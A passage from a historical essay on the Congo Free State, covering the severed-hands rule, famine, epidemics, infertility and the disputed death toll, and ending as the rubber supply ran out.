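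The paperwork disturbed the commissioners. Officers who had gone out to collect a late tax reported booty, prisoners of war and many enemies killed. Their superiors forwarded the reports with remarks on marching order and troop placement, but rarely asked whether the soldiers had been right to shoot. According to Macalpine's abstract, the Commission concluded that both the officers and their superiors believed they were at war.

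Expeditions also imposed fines. Early in 1903 about thirty soldiers under a European officer occupied a town near Coquilhatville that had failed to send its chickens. The officer took 25 men away as labourers and fined the town 55,000 brass rods, or 2,750 francs. The only law Casement could find that might have applied dated from 1886. It allowed only a court to impose penalties, up to seven days in prison and a fine of 200 francs. To pay the town's fine, parents sold their children for 1,000 rods each. Casement traced two of these children and arranged for their return. The fines did not appear in the public accounts, because the officer who imposed them could spend them on his own station.

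Some punishments made the next delivery harder. One village on Lake Tumba was three weeks behind with fish for an army camp, so soldiers seized ten of its men and eight of its canoes. Four of the men died on the way home or soon afterwards, and the camp kept the better canoes. A neighbour told Casement this was stupid, since the village needed both the men and the canoes to catch fish. The state made the same mistake on a larger scale around the lake. It began to demand rubber there in 1893, fought the inhabitants for four or five years to get it, and then gave up on rubber in the district.

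For the officers, an expedition could succeed even if the village it destroyed never delivered rubber again. Hochschild writes that troops sometimes shot everyone in sight so that neighbouring communities would understand what refusal meant. After people from Inongo cut down rubber vines, Jules Jacques, the commissioner of the Lake Leopold II district, wrote to the head of one of his posts, telling him to warn them that if they cut one more he would "exterminate them to the last man". Roes, who quotes the letter, regards it as an extreme example. Jacques plainly despised these people and called them scum, but he threatened to kill them only if they cut another vine.

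### A hand for every cartridge

Officers worried that soldiers would waste cartridges on hunting or save them for a mutiny, since the Force Publique had mutinied several times. They could not watch every shot, so they demanded proof. For each cartridge a soldier used, he had to bring back the right hand of a person he had killed.

Officers wanted soldiers to use cartridges only on people who resisted, and they checked this by counting hands. The hand was a proxy measure, a countable stand-in for what the officers wanted, and a soldier could produce one without having used his cartridge as intended. A soldier who had shot an antelope for his supper, for example, could account for the missing cartridge by cutting a hand from someone who was still alive.

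Casement found a description of this in an old diary. The diarist had recorded what an officer from the Momboyo river, on his way home sick, told him. The officer said that a company on the Bussira got ten tons of rubber a month with 150 guns, while the state got thirteen tons on the Momboyo with 130. The state therefore needed ten guns for each ton and the company fifteen. The officer also said that the state's side had used 6,000 cartridges in six months, which the diarist took to mean that soldiers had killed or mutilated 6,000 people.

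That total is unreliable. It counts one victim per cartridge because the rule required one, but the officer had just explained how soldiers got round the rule. It also omits people who died without being shot, including the children that the diary says soldiers killed with their rifle butts. The officer died soon after the conversation, so nobody could question him.

The demand for hands is much better attested. In 1899 William Sheppard, an African American Presbyterian missionary, visited a chief near the Kasai river who was fighting on the state's side. The chief showed him 81 right hands drying over a fire and said he had to show the state how many people he had killed. Missionaries at Ikoko, on Lake Tumba, told the Commission that around 1895 they had seen soldiers in a canoe with a basket of a dozen to twenty hands, heading for the state post at Bikoro. Some units had a "keeper of the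 hands", who smoked them so that they would last until an officer could count them. These accounts come from places far apart, and in all of them the hands were meant for officials.

In some places soldiers seem to have received rewards for hands. The Swedish missionary E. V. Sjöblom told a London meeting in 1897 that a state officer paid soldiers in brass rods for baskets of hands. One soldier had told him that the commissioner would shorten their service if they brought plenty. Such rewards would have given soldiers a reason to collect more hands than they needed to account for their cartridges.

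### The dispute over living victims

Historians disagree about whether the regime cut hands from living people as a matter of policy. Hochschild describes the severing of hands as deliberate. Jean Stengers and Daniël Vangroenweghe, both Belgian historians of the Free State, find no systematic practice of cutting hands from living people who brought in too little rubber. They think most survivors who were missing a hand had been shot by a soldier who mistook them for dead. David Van Reybrouck, another Belgian historian, agrees that living people sometimes had their hands cut off but thinks photographs of survivors have made this seem more common than it was. He links the severed hands to the control of ammunition and to killing.

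The Commission's evidence mostly supports the Belgian historians. The commissioners saw six mutilated people. Three said that a soldier or sentry had wounded them, thought they were dead and cut off a hand. A sentry had cut off a hand and a foot of a boy of about ten to take his copper rings, and a *capita* had cut off a woman's foot for the same reason after she refused to have sex with him. The sixth said that he had lost his hand while hunting. No witness accused a white man of mutilating a living person or ordering anyone to do so. The king had chosen the commissioners, so this finding calls for caution, but Macalpine, who disputes many of their conclusions in his footnotes, does not dispute this one.

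He does object to their account of how the practice began. The Commission called cutting up the dead an old local custom that soldiers had been slow to abandon and that some white officers had probably tolerated at first. The missionaries all denied this, and even the most experienced had never seen or heard of such a custom. They believed the sentries had started cutting off hands to prove to their white chiefs that they had killed. The missionaries are more convincing on this point, because an old custom would not explain why officers wanted the number of hands to match the number of cartridges.

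One of the Commission's examples of the custom was a man from the village of Wala who brought a child's hand and foot to the mission at Baringa. He is almost certainly Nsala, the subject of the best-known photograph from the Free State. The missionary Alice Seeley Harris took it in May 1904, and it shows him looking at the hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter. Abir's guards had killed her, her mother and a boy because the village's rubber was not ready. The Commission reported that the father had cut off the hand and foot himself, as proof of murder. But he told the missionaries that the guards had cut up the child and that he had snatched up what he could as evidence.

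A few cases fit neither explanation well. Villagers brought Casement a boy of about seven and said that, during a raid over missing rubber, a La Lulanga sentry had knocked him down with a gun butt and then cut off his hand. The sentry had not shot the boy, so he had no cartridge to account for, yet the sentries took the hand away along with the dead chief's hand.

Hochschild's claim is therefore strongest for the dead, whose hands officers demanded and counted. For the living, the evidence suggests that mutilation was more a foreseeable result of that demand than something officers ordered. The officer on the Momboyo knew that his soldiers cut hands from living people to cover cartridges they had used on game, and he described the rule as standard practice everywhere. Mutilation also deprived the regime of workers, which is reportedly why Leopold objected to it. But soldiers had to account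 for their cartridges and not for the rubber that a man with one hand could no longer collect.

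## Hunger, disease and missing births

Rifles, whips and prisons killed many people in the Free State, but hunger and disease probably killed far more. Even Hochschild, the regime's best-known modern critic, accepts this. Roes notes that this is the usual pattern in mass violence and gives the example of the wars in the Congo after 1996. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that those wars had caused 5.4 million deaths, only 0.4 per cent of them directly from violence. Most of the others died of infections, malnutrition and complications around birth. Under the Free State, the population also declined because couples had fewer children.

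Unlike shootings by sentries, these losses required no decision to kill, which is why they matter to the question of indifference. A village could run short of cassava a year or two after its men stopped clearing land without anyone having chosen that outcome.

### Famine in Abir's territory

Villagers along the Maringa and Lopori rivers grew yams and cassava on plots they cut from the forest. The soil wore out after a few harvests, so they regularly had to clear new land. Men did the clearing, but Abir kept them away looking for rubber for most of every fortnight. Harms found that the women therefore went on planting the old fields, which yielded less and less. Sentries also stole crops and farm animals, so a family could go hungry even if it met its quota.

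Famine struck the post at Bonginda in 1899. In 1900, Abir's most profitable year, missionaries recorded a "terrible famine" across the concession. The villagers' descendants call the whole time of company rule *Lonkali*, the period of famine. Farther east, in the Lomami Company's concession, the Mbole called the effect of rubber work *wando wo limolo*, "tax-caused loss of weight".

Van Reybrouck describes fields lying fallow and people living on a few staples, which left them weak and malnourished. Punitive expeditions burned crops as well as houses. People who escaped into the forest left their gardens behind, and a new garden takes months to produce food. Viscount Mountmorres, a British visitor who toured Abir's concession in 1905, found abandoned villages throughout it and people living deep in the forest under makeshift shelters of leaves.

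The demographer Anatole Romaniuk (2013) takes a more favourable view of the colonial food supply, arguing in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme* that crops from abroad spread and chronic famine almost disappeared. He is describing the whole period from 1885 to 1940, and gradual improvement over those decades is compatible with a famine in Abir's territory in 1900.

### How the epidemics spread

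Smallpox, dysentery and sleeping sickness all spread more easily when large numbers of people move around, and the Free State moved soldiers, porters and labourers over long distances. Smallpox passes from person to person, and dysentery spreads through dirty water and food. Tsetse flies carry sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. A fly that bites an infected traveller can later infect people who have never left their village.

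Roes describes military columns that included white officers, African mercenaries, allied fighters, slaves, porters, women and children. The columns lived off the villages they passed, which brought them into close contact with people along the way. Steamers carried soldiers and workers between river ports. According to Roes, sleeping sickness and smallpox spread along these routes.

*The Colonial Disease* (Lyons 2002), by the historian Maryinez Lyons, is the fullest study of sleeping sickness in the north of the country. Its title comes from the Congolese name for the illness. Lyons argues that colonisation made many diseases worse, although Belgians liked to present Western medicine as one of their gifts to Africa. The state began demanding labour and taxes almost as soon as it set up a post, and some communities suffered famine and epidemics under the strain. She considers the way the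 state recruited and moved workers crucial to understanding the outbreaks.

Smallpox reached Abir's territory from two directions. One epidemic came from the east, reaching the upper Lopori in 1893 and Bongandanga in 1901. Another came from the west, wiping out villages on the Lulonga in 1899 and reaching Basankusu in 1902. By 1900 people on the Lulonga also had sleeping sickness, which then spread up the Maringa and the Lopori.

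Harms found that lung and intestinal diseases killed twenty times as many people in the concession as smallpox and sleeping sickness together. Nobody registered deaths throughout the concession, so the ratio must rest on partial records, but only a very large error would change the ranking. Lung and intestinal infections are especially dangerous to people who are underfed, sleep in the open and drink whatever water they find. At least one missionary linked the rise in illness to rubber collecting.

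### Two estimates of the causes of death

The most detailed local study covers the Kuba and their neighbours the Kete, in the Kasai region. The historian Jan Vansina estimated that violence killed less than five per cent of their population and that disease killed many more. By his account, the Kuba population grew between 1880 and 1900, then fell by a quarter by 1919, mainly because of sickness. He thought food shortages had lowered people's resistance to disease. He found that dysentery could kill 30 to 60 per cent of the inhabitants where it became established.

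Vansina had no register of deaths to work from. He arrived in the Congo as an anthropologist in January 1953 and went to live among the Bushoong, the ruling group of the Kuba, according to the Musée royal de l'Afrique Centrale, the Belgian museum that holds his papers. Much later he combined what he had learned there with written sources and generalised from particular cases. The result is an informed judgement by someone who knew the area very well, but it gives at best a rough idea of the proportions.

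The five per cent figure is a share of the population, not of the deaths. If a quarter of the Kuba disappeared and violence killed just under five per cent of the population in the same years, violence would account for up to a fifth of the loss. Some people who died of disease were probably also victims of violence in a looser sense, such as a woman who caught dysentery in the forest after fleeing soldiers.

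The historian Jacques Depelchin (2021), in *On how not to write about being colonized*, accuses Vansina of treating colonisation as basically benign and of neglecting the lasting effects of its violence, including the psychological ones. Depelchin offers no rival estimate of deaths, but he draws attention to a weak point, Vansina's view that the experience of the Bushoong and Kete was broadly valid for the rural Congo. That is doubtful for deaths from violence, because the Kasai was open to competing traders until 1902, while Abir and Anversoise had been forcing people to collect rubber since the early 1890s. The share who died violently in those concessions may have been much higher.

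Hochschild repeats a second widely quoted figure, that sleeping sickness killed as many as 500,000 Congolese in 1901 alone. Nobody could have counted the deaths, since the country had no census until 1924 and officials lived in scattered stations. A team of British scientists did not conclude until 1904 that the disease was epidemic in parts of the Free State. The figure must therefore be an extrapolation from what Europeans saw in some places to large areas they had not visited.

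Romaniuk's numbers allow a rough check on the estimate that sleeping sickness killed 500,000 people in 1901. He puts the population in 1900 at nine or ten million and assumes that about 42 in every thousand people died each year, which makes some 380,000 to 420,000 deaths from all causes in an ordinary year. Sleeping sickness alone would have killed more than that. This is possible in a terrible epidemic, and more plausible if the population was larger than he thought, but the estimate is safer as a sign of how serious the disease looked to observers than as a measurement.

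### Missing births

Couples had fewer chances to conceive when the husband spent most of the month in the forest or a sentry held the wife hostage. Severe hunger also makes pregnancy less likely. But the best evidence concerns venereal disease, mainly gonorrhoea, which can leave women and men infertile, and syphilis, which causes miscarriages and stillbirths.

Colonial officials long misunderstood why so few children were being born. In 1912 the Commission for the Protection of Natives, an official advisory body, blamed abortion and asked the police to pursue it without mercy. Others thought that Africans were refusing to have children out of despair at European rule. In 1956 Romaniuk visited a village near Boende, in a territory where 40 per cent of women were childless. Women crowded round him asking for medicine to help them have children, although he told them he was not a doctor.

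He directed a national survey there between 1955 and 1957 that recorded how many women of each age had never had a live birth. He thought the figure for women past the usual childbearing years should not have exceeded about 6 per cent.

| Percentage of women with no live birth, 1955–57 | Aged 30–34 | Aged 45–54 | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemena, in the north-west | 7.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Maniema, in the east | 26.5 | 23.5 | 34.3 |
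| Tshuapa, including part of Abir's old concession | 40.5 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| Haut-Uele, in the north-east | 48.2 | 36.9 | 27.5 |
| Whole country | 22.4 | 20.5 | 17.6 |

Romaniuk argues that slave traders brought the infections before Leopold's state existed. Raiders from Zanzibar reached Maniema early, and the oldest women there were the most often childless. In Tshuapa and Haut-Uele, which the raiders reached later, childlessness was more common among younger women. He thinks colonial rule then caused a second wave by moving workers around and gathering single men in camps and towns. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", blamed the state's African soldiers for spreading local outbreaks more widely by having sex with women in many places. Lemkin wrote about those soldiers with open contempt, but armed men with power over one village after another would certainly have spread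 such infections.

Missing births alone could have caused a steep decline in population. Romaniuk calculated how a population with a life expectancy of 25 years would change at different levels of childlessness. With 6 per cent of women childless and an average of eight births per woman, the population would double in 46 years. With 30 per cent childless and four births, it would shrink by 1 per cent a year, or about a fifth over the Free State's 23 years, even with no extra deaths. With 50 per cent childless and three births, it would halve in 35 years.

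The calculation assumes constant mortality, so it cannot rule out a rise in deaths. The survey also provides little evidence about births in the 1890s, because its oldest group consisted mostly of women born between about 1885 and 1900, who had most of their childbearing years after Belgium took over. In Tshuapa, these women were less often childless than later generations, so infertility in Abir's old territory was worst after the rubber regime. Romaniuk declines to estimate the population before 1900, and in one passage he blames the depopulation above all on sleeping sickness, which fits badly with his main argument.

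His warning against blaming rubber for every empty village is better supported. Areas of high infertility largely coincided with areas of forced rubber collection, which he suspects misled earlier observers. Yet Gemena lay in the rubber zone and had 56 births per thousand people a year, one of the highest rates in the country. His own explanation has a similar weakness, because slave raiding and rubber collection also overlapped. By 1892 the raiders held the whole eastern half of what became Abir's concession, so location alone cannot separate the effects of raiding from those of rubber collection there.

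Romaniuk also doubts that men's absence reduced births much. In the 1950s many men from the Kwango district were away working, leaving about 76 men for every 100 women, yet women there had nearly eight children on average. But those men came and went, and their wives were not prisoners, so the comparison does not rule out a larger effect where men spent 24 days a month in the forest and sentries locked up the women.

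### Medical care and the child colonies

The Free State spent little on keeping people alive. In the late 1890s it spent more than half its budget on the army. Romaniuk, who praises the later Belgian campaigns against sleeping sickness, calls the medical help of the early years elementary.

Two railways show how much difference ordinary precautions could make. Smallpox, dysentery and other infections killed workers of every origin on the line from Matadi to Leopoldville, built between 1889 and 1898. Of 540 labourers brought from China, 300 died or left. The Belgian administration employed up to 15,000 men to build a longer line from Katanga to the Kasai between 1923 and 1928. Smallpox broke out there too, but doctors vaccinated the workers when the first cases appeared, and the project had no major loss of life. Medicine had improved by then, but smallpox vaccine had already existed for more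 than ninety years when work began at Matadi.

Leopold also approved "child colonies", schools where Catholic missionaries trained boys as workers and soldiers. They were the only schools the state paid for. The state described the pupils as orphans, but its men often took them by force. According to Hochschild, more than half of the children sent to these schools died of disease, and thousands more died on the forced marches there. In one group of 108 boys, only 62 survived the march, and eight of those died within a week.

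The state wanted these boys to live and become soldiers, so hatred explains their deaths poorly. But it kept sending children to schools where most of them died. Indifference describes this better than ignorance, because the missionaries could see how many pupils they were burying.

### Whether the epidemics would have come anyway

Stengers and other Belgian historians have argued that the population decline was only marginally connected with the atrocities. They attribute most of it to epidemics and hold that Europeans bore little responsibility for them. Some of the chronology supports this. Smallpox was on the upper Lopori in 1893, the year Abir established its headquarters at the other end of the river system. Sleeping sickness also became epidemic in the 1890s in Portuguese Angola, which Leopold did not control. Romaniuk adds that the rubber concessions covered no more than a quarter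 of the country and that the state was too weak in its early years to cause destruction on the scale its critics claim.

Roes accepts that violence did not directly cause most of the decline, but argues that forced labour made people more vulnerable to diseases they might otherwise have survived. Soldiers burned their crops and drove them from their homes, and the labour tax exhausted them and kept them from their farms. He calls the effect considerable but immeasurable. Even if those who imposed forced labour did not cause the diseases, they were responsible for the deaths of people who could otherwise have survived them.

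Roes also points out that some areas without major epidemics lost many people. This would be a strong objection if those losses were well documented, but his example comes from a study of Thesiger, the British consul, and he concedes elsewhere that it is not always clear whether a local decline came from deaths, fewer births or people moving away. The size of the rubber zone is weaker evidence than Romaniuk suggests, since Roes finds a severe crisis well outside it, where people still had to feed the posts and carry the state's loads.

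The historian Roger Anstey found a strong oral tradition that the rubber policy had caused more death and depopulation than either sleeping sickness or smallpox. People may remember a cruel sentry more readily than an infection, but they also saw who was hungry and exhausted when the infection came. Harms's finding that the main killers in Abir's territory were lung and bowel diseases gives their view some medical support, because these diseases thrive among people weakened by hunger and exposure. The argument that the epidemics would have come anyway mostly concerns smallpox and sleeping sickness.

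A fair test would compare districts that had the same epidemics but different demands for labour. Roes called in 2010 for a more precise geography of this kind. Without it, nobody can say how many of the people who died of disease would have lived under a milder government. The number seems very likely to have been large, because the regime both spread infections and weakened the people who caught them.

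Free State officials defended themselves by blaming the falling population on smallpox and sleeping sickness. Leopold invited experts from the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine to help fight disease. According to Lyons, he wanted to preserve the labour force and quiet his British critics. The visiting scientists declared a sleeping sickness epidemic in 1904, the same year the Governor-General told his district commissioners that the labour tax must bring in more.

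## How many people died

Estimates of the population decline run from about one million to ten million, mainly because nobody knows how many people lived in the territory in 1885. The Belgian administration took the first census in 1924, sixteen years after Leopold's rule ended, and put the population at about ten million. Any calculation of the loss has to subtract that figure from a guess at the 1885 population.

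### The population in 1885

Guesses at the population varied widely. E. D. Morel, the journalist who led the British campaign against the regime, put it at "20 million souls". According to an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, it fell from 20 or 30 million to 8 million, 2 million below the 1924 census count. Few Europeans had gone far from the rivers, and anyone who assumed that the rest of the basin was as densely populated as the banks would have greatly overestimated the total.

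The historians William Roger Louis and Jean Stengers dismissed estimates of the starting population as "wild guesses" and called attempts like Morel's to calculate the loss "figments of the imagination". Stengers was hardly neutral, since he blamed epidemics rather than Europeans for most of the decline, but he was right about the starting population, and nobody has since found a count from the 1880s.

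Officials made some counts before 1924. Kivilu's (1974) survey of the sources for the country's population history lists a 1921 article on depopulation and the counts of 1917. But the Free State had ended nine years before the 1917 counts, so they cannot show how many people lived there before it existed.

### How Hochschild reached ten million

Hochschild's 1998 book *King Leopold's Ghost* made ten million the best-known figure. The figure combines two Belgian sources. In 1919 a government commission judged that the population had fallen by about half, and in 1924 the census found about ten million people. If both are right, the population fell by about ten million, from about 20 million.

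The same calculation works for any other share. If a share *f* of the population is gone and *P* people remain, the starting population was *P* ÷ (1 − *f*), and the loss is that number minus *P*. In the table, *P* is ten million.

| Share of the population lost | Implied population at the start | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 12.5 million | 2.5 million |
| One-quarter | 13.3 million | 3.3 million |
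| One-third | 15 million | 5 million |
| Two-fifths | 16.7 million | 6.7 million |
| One-half | 20 million | 10 million |
| Three-quarters | 40 million | 30 million |

Some researchers estimate that the population fell by a fifth over the first forty years of colonial rule. With the census Hochschild used, that implies a loss one quarter as large as his figure. Lemkin thought that three-quarters of the population had died, which would require a starting population of 40 million, higher than even the *Britannica*'s estimate.

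The estimate of 10 million depends much more on the commission's judgement that the population fell by half than on the 1924 census. If the census missed a million people, a loss of half would be 11 million. If the population fell by two-fifths instead of half, the loss would be under 7 million. The commissioners could easily have been wrong by that much, because they had no count from the 1880s.

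They also relied on figures from the rubber provinces, where conditions were worst. Hochschild cites further research, by Vansina and others, that used police and church records, genealogies, diaries and oral traditions and broadly agreed with the commission. This research supports a loss of half the population in the places those sources describe, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the country.

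If a quarter of the original population lived in the worst-hit districts, and those districts lost half their people while everywhere else lost a tenth, the country as a whole would have lost a fifth. Its population would have fallen from 12.5 million to 10 million, even though an investigator in the rubber districts would have found half the people gone. For the whole country to have lost half, the other districts would have had to lose half as well.

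Belgian officials may also have been inclined to see decline. Sanderson's *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité* found fears of depopulation in most colonial writing on population, though they varied by region. Romaniuk agrees that the theme dominated discussion from 1885 to 1940, and adds that writers usually attributed the decline to excess deaths. The colony was short of workers, so officials had a practical reason to worry about empty villages. This does not prove the commissioners wrong, and it is hard to see what they stood to gain by reporting that half the colony's inhabitants had disappeared. But the calculation uses their "half" as if it were a measurement, when it was only an impression.

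Lowes and Montero's toll of ten million also covers a longer period than Leopold's rule. It runs from 1880 to 1920, which includes five years before the Free State and twelve years after it. Vansina estimated that influenza killed five per cent of the Congolese. If he meant the pandemic of 1918–19, roughly half a million of the deaths came a decade after Belgium took over. The figure could also understate the deaths under Leopold, since any recovery in population between 1908 and 1924 would hide part of the earlier fall.

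### Population decline and deaths

A fall in population is not a death toll, because populations also shrink when fewer children are born or people move away. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, an ordinary decade has 40 births and 40 deaths. Then a company imposes a rubber quota, and over the next ten years there are 30 births and 50 deaths, and five villagers move across the border. The village now has 75 people, a decline of 25, but only ten more people have died than usual. The rest of the decline comes from ten fewer births and the five people who moved.

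Population loss can also be smaller than the number of extra deaths. If 60 people had died and 60 had been born, the village would still have 100 inhabitants, and a census would show no loss despite 20 extra deaths.

The example also shows why "ten million people died" is unclear. Fifty villagers died in the bad decade, but 40 would have died anyway. If about 42 in every thousand Congolese died each year, as Romaniuk assumed, a steady population of ten million would have had 9.7 million deaths between 1885 and 1908 under any government. Measuring the regime's effect requires the number of deaths above the usual level, which cannot be calculated from the 1919 and 1924 figures.

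Hochschild names a collapsing birth rate as one of the causes of the population's fall, along with murder, hunger and disease. Writers who repeat his figure often count the whole decline as deaths, as Lowes and Montero do. But by Romaniuk's calculation, a population in which 30 per cent of women are childless shrinks by about a fifth in 23 years without any extra deaths. That would account for the entire fall of 2.5 million. The famines, prisons and shootings certainly caused extra deaths, but nobody can calculate their number from the decline.

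Migration is a smaller problem for the national total, because only migrants who left the country count as lost. It matters more for local evidence, because a visitor to an abandoned village could not easily tell whether its people had died or fled into the forest. Much of the case that the population fell by half came from observers in districts that many people had fled.

### Sanderson's three scenarios

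Jean-Paul Sanderson, a Belgian demographer, tried to make up for the missing count by working backwards from better data. In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, he started with the ages and sexes recorded in colonial counts and surveys. He compared them with model life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age and are used where local death records are poor. He also used tables showing the mix of ages a population settles into if its birth and death rates stay constant. He then estimated mortality between 1937 and 1956 from the number of people alive in each age group, and found that colonial sources had understated it.

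He then projected the population back from 1955 to 1885. In the simplest form of this technique, suppose a district had 200 women aged 50 in 1955, and the life table shows that one girl in four lives to that age. About 800 girls must have been born there in 1905. If only one in five lived that long, the number rises to 1,000. Repeating this for every age group rebuilds the earlier population, but the result depends more on the assumed death rates the further back the projection goes. Anyone alive in 1885 was about 70 or older in 1955, and very few such people were left.

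Sanderson put the population in 1885 at around 10 to 15 million. In his chapter of *Koloniaal Congo* (2020), a Dutch-language collection on Belgian colonial history, he modelled three scenarios to test which declines were demographically possible. The declines ranged from about one million to five million people. He considered the lowest figure the most reasonable and the highest very extreme but still possible. Given a population of ten million in 1924, the lowest figure means a fall of about 9 per cent and the highest a fall of about 33 per cent.

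A rough calculation shows why ten million is hard to fit into a model of this kind. The calculation assumes that the population had already fallen to ten million by 1908 and that the whole fall happened during the Free State's 23 years.

| Fall in population | Yearly excess of deaths over births, per thousand people |
|---|---|
| 1 million (from 11 million) | 4 |
| 5 million (from 15 million) | 18 |
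| 10 million (from 20 million) | 30 |

If births and deaths were both 42 per thousand before the regime, an excess of 30 could mean that deaths rose to 57 and births fell to 27. These would have to be averages for the whole country over 23 years, including the years before rubber collection began and areas that the state barely reached, though some districts may well have suffered that badly. Spreading the loss over the forty years from 1880 to 1920 reduces the excess to about 17 per thousand, which is easier to believe, but much of the decline would then fall outside Leopold's reign.

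Sanderson's range also has weaknesses. He had no direct evidence of mortality before 1937, so he had to assume the death rates that matter most here. His objection that a scenario is extreme has limited force, because the regime itself was extreme, at least in the concessions. His work is still the best guide to the total, because he asked what birth and death rates each figure would require, which the 1919 commission apparently did not.

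### Vansina's change of mind

Hochschild drew on Vansina's earlier work, which had supported a loss of half the population. Vansina later dropped that claim. In a chapter of *Being Colonized* (2010) titled "Were The Kuba Nearly Wiped Out?", he concluded that they were not. The Kuba population rose during the first two decades of Leopold's rule, then fell by a quarter between 1900 and 1919.

That loss of a quarter is measured from a peak. If, for example, 100 Kuba in 1880 had become 120 by 1900, losing a quarter would leave 90, only a tenth fewer than in 1880. Vansina also pointed out that birth and death rates were both high before colonial rule, so populations already rose and fell a good deal. The size of a decline may therefore depend a lot on the starting year.

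He also concluded that figures from the rubber provinces could not readily be extended to the whole Congo. The same caution applies to his own figure. A national loss of a quarter would come to 3.3 million people, but the Kuba were one people among many and lived far from the big northern concessions. Their history is good evidence against a uniform collapse across the country, though it cannot show what happened on the Maringa or the Mongala.

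Some later authors nevertheless cite Vansina's 2010 book in support of ten million deaths. Lowes and Montero do so in their 2021 article, alongside Hochschild's book. In an earlier column for the economics site VoxEU, they wrote that Vansina and Hochschild had both estimated that ten million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Citing the 2010 book for this figure appears to be a mistake, because in it Vansina abandoned the claim that half the population was lost. Depelchin, who was critical of the book, also read it as a retreat from Vansina's earlier agreement with Hochschild, although he was referring to the word "genocide" and not the number of deaths.

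The mistake makes the estimate of ten million deaths look better supported than it is. Readers see two historians agreeing, when one had supplied part of the other's evidence and later changed his mind about it.

### Other estimates

Casement's 1904 report is the source of an estimate that the population had fallen by three million. The journalist Neal Ascherson, who wrote a biography of Leopold, thought this almost certainly too low. In the 1950s the American journalist John Gunther put the deaths at five to eight million, and the writer Peter Forbath later estimated at least five million. None of these men had a population count from the 1880s. Their estimates differ because they guessed differently, and their rough agreement on a figure in the millions is not independent confirmation.

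The Congolese historian Isidore Ndaywel è Nziem estimates that the population fell by between five and ten million. His minimum of five million is the top of Sanderson's range, a figure Sanderson considers barely possible.

Romaniuk estimated the population in 1900 at nine or ten million, much the same as in the 1924 census. If he was right, nearly all of any large fall took place before 1900. A drop from 20 million to 10 million would have had to happen in the fifteen years after 1885. Deaths would have had to exceed births by about 46 per thousand each year, even though Abir and Anversoise did not exist for the first seven of those years. Romaniuk's figure is also an estimate, but if it is accepted, a loss of ten million is very hard to defend.

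The argument over numbers has also become an argument about motives. The historian Georgi Verbeeck notes that critics dismiss works with the highest figures as "wild", while scholars who stress the lack of data are called minimalists or revisionists, as though they wanted to excuse the atrocities. Idesbald Goddeeris, a Belgian historian, criticised several Belgian books published around 2010, including Van Reybrouck's, for taking a softened view. He wrote that they acknowledged the terror but emphasised that the number of victims was unknown and that the worst of it happened in particular regions. Both points are true, but Goddeeris's criticism is fair when an author uses them to play down the subject, because the terror was no milder for the people who lived in those regions.

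Nobody seems to have published a new calculation of the total since Sanderson's in 2020. Lowes and Montero's 2021 article repeated the older figure. The present evidence better supports a population fall of between one and five million than a fall of ten million. Ten million is possible only if the country had far more people in 1885 than Sanderson thinks and districts outside the rubber zone lost people almost as fast as those inside it.

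### Findings that hold at every figure

Even the smallest of these estimates, a fall from 11 million people to 10 million, is a catastrophe. It means that the country lost the equivalent of one inhabitant in eleven, and the loss was heavily concentrated in some places.

The evidence of what happened in those places, including the records of the quota, the hostages and the famine of 1900, does not depend on the national total. It holds whether the Free State started with 11 million people or 20 million. If the daily death rates that Harms found for the prisons at Bongandanga and Mompono lasted throughout 1899, between about 2,200 and 7,300 prisoners died at those two posts that year, and Abir had 47 other posts by 1903.

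Similarly, Lowes and Montero's mistaken citation does not affect their main findings, which require no estimate of how many people died. They used surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living just inside the old borders of Abir and Anversoise with people just outside. Those borders ran along rivers in unmapped country, so the two sides had been alike in geography and culture. More than a century later, people on the inside had about 1.5 fewer years of schooling, were 20 per cent poorer and were shorter for their age, a sign of worse health over a lifetime.

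The total also does not show why they died. An indifferent ruler may cause ten million deaths and a hateful one a few thousand, so the size of an estimate is not evidence for or against hatred.

Other claims do depend on the death toll. Nobody can safely say that half the people of the Congo died under Leopold, or rank his regime against other mass killings by the number of dead. Estimates of deaths per tonne of rubber exported are also unreliable, because they could be ten times too high.

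## How the rubber ran out and the regime ended

The Free State's rubber income depended on vines and people to tap them, and by 1904 Abir's territory was running short of both. The company produced roughly 1,000 tonnes of rubber in 1903 and about half that in 1904. In 1906 it gave up control of its concession. Several people had foreseen these shortages, but the men who could have slowed the collection earned more when rubber was collected faster.

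### The dying vines

Abir's forests had few vines from the start, about one to the acre. A collector could tap a vine and leave it alive, but the latex ran slowly, and he sometimes had to climb a tree and hold a pot under the cut all day. It was quicker to chop the vine down and squeeze the latex out on the ground. A man who faced the whip or his wife's imprisonment at the next weighing had little reason to think about next year's latex. If he spared a vine, someone from another village might cut it anyway. Within 18 months of the post at Basankusu opening, no vines remained within ten kilometres of it.

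Casement noted in 1903 that rubber quotas kept rising as the vines ran out. The Bongandanga district had been delivering seven tons a month, and Abir hoped for ten. Longer walks left collectors less time to search, so they cut more vines and had to walk even farther the next time. By 1904 vines were becoming scarce as far as fifty miles from the posts, and villages fought one another over what was left. Harms found that the exhausted areas eventually merged, and that Abir then lost control of the territory.

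Some people destroyed vines on purpose, believing that the company would leave once the rubber was gone. They turned out to be right.

Abir banned destructive cutting in 1892 and again in 1904, with little effect. In 1902 the state raised the number of vines or trees the company had to plant from 150 to 500 for every tonne exported. On paper, the plantation at Bongandanga held more than a million plants by 1903, and a year later each post had about a hundred workers tending its own plantation. Yet there is no evidence that any of these plantations produced rubber. The state's forestry officers found some that were smaller than the rules required and others that did not exist. Some posts had planted a similar-looking vine that gave no rubber.

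The state then made Abir plant a vine called *Clitandra*, which inspectors could recognise more easily but took eight years to yield. An agent usually stayed at a post for two years, so the rubber from his vines would have gone to his fourth successor. The number of plants was a proxy for future supply, and agents met the required number without doing anything to secure that supply.

Abir's thirty-year concession gave its owners reason to be patient, but they recovered their money so quickly that they had little to lose if the forest had no rubber left by 1906. The company paid a dividend of 1,100 francs on each 500-franc share in 1898, and by 1899 it had written off its entire initial investment. Anversoise was also in a hurry. A magistrate's account on CongoForum, a website about the Congo, quotes one of its directors, who asked only for rubber, as much and as fast as possible. The magistrate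 adds that district commissioners were usually on very good terms with company directors. He also repeats a rumour that three commissioners took large bonuses from the companies, but offers no proof.

### Flight and revolt

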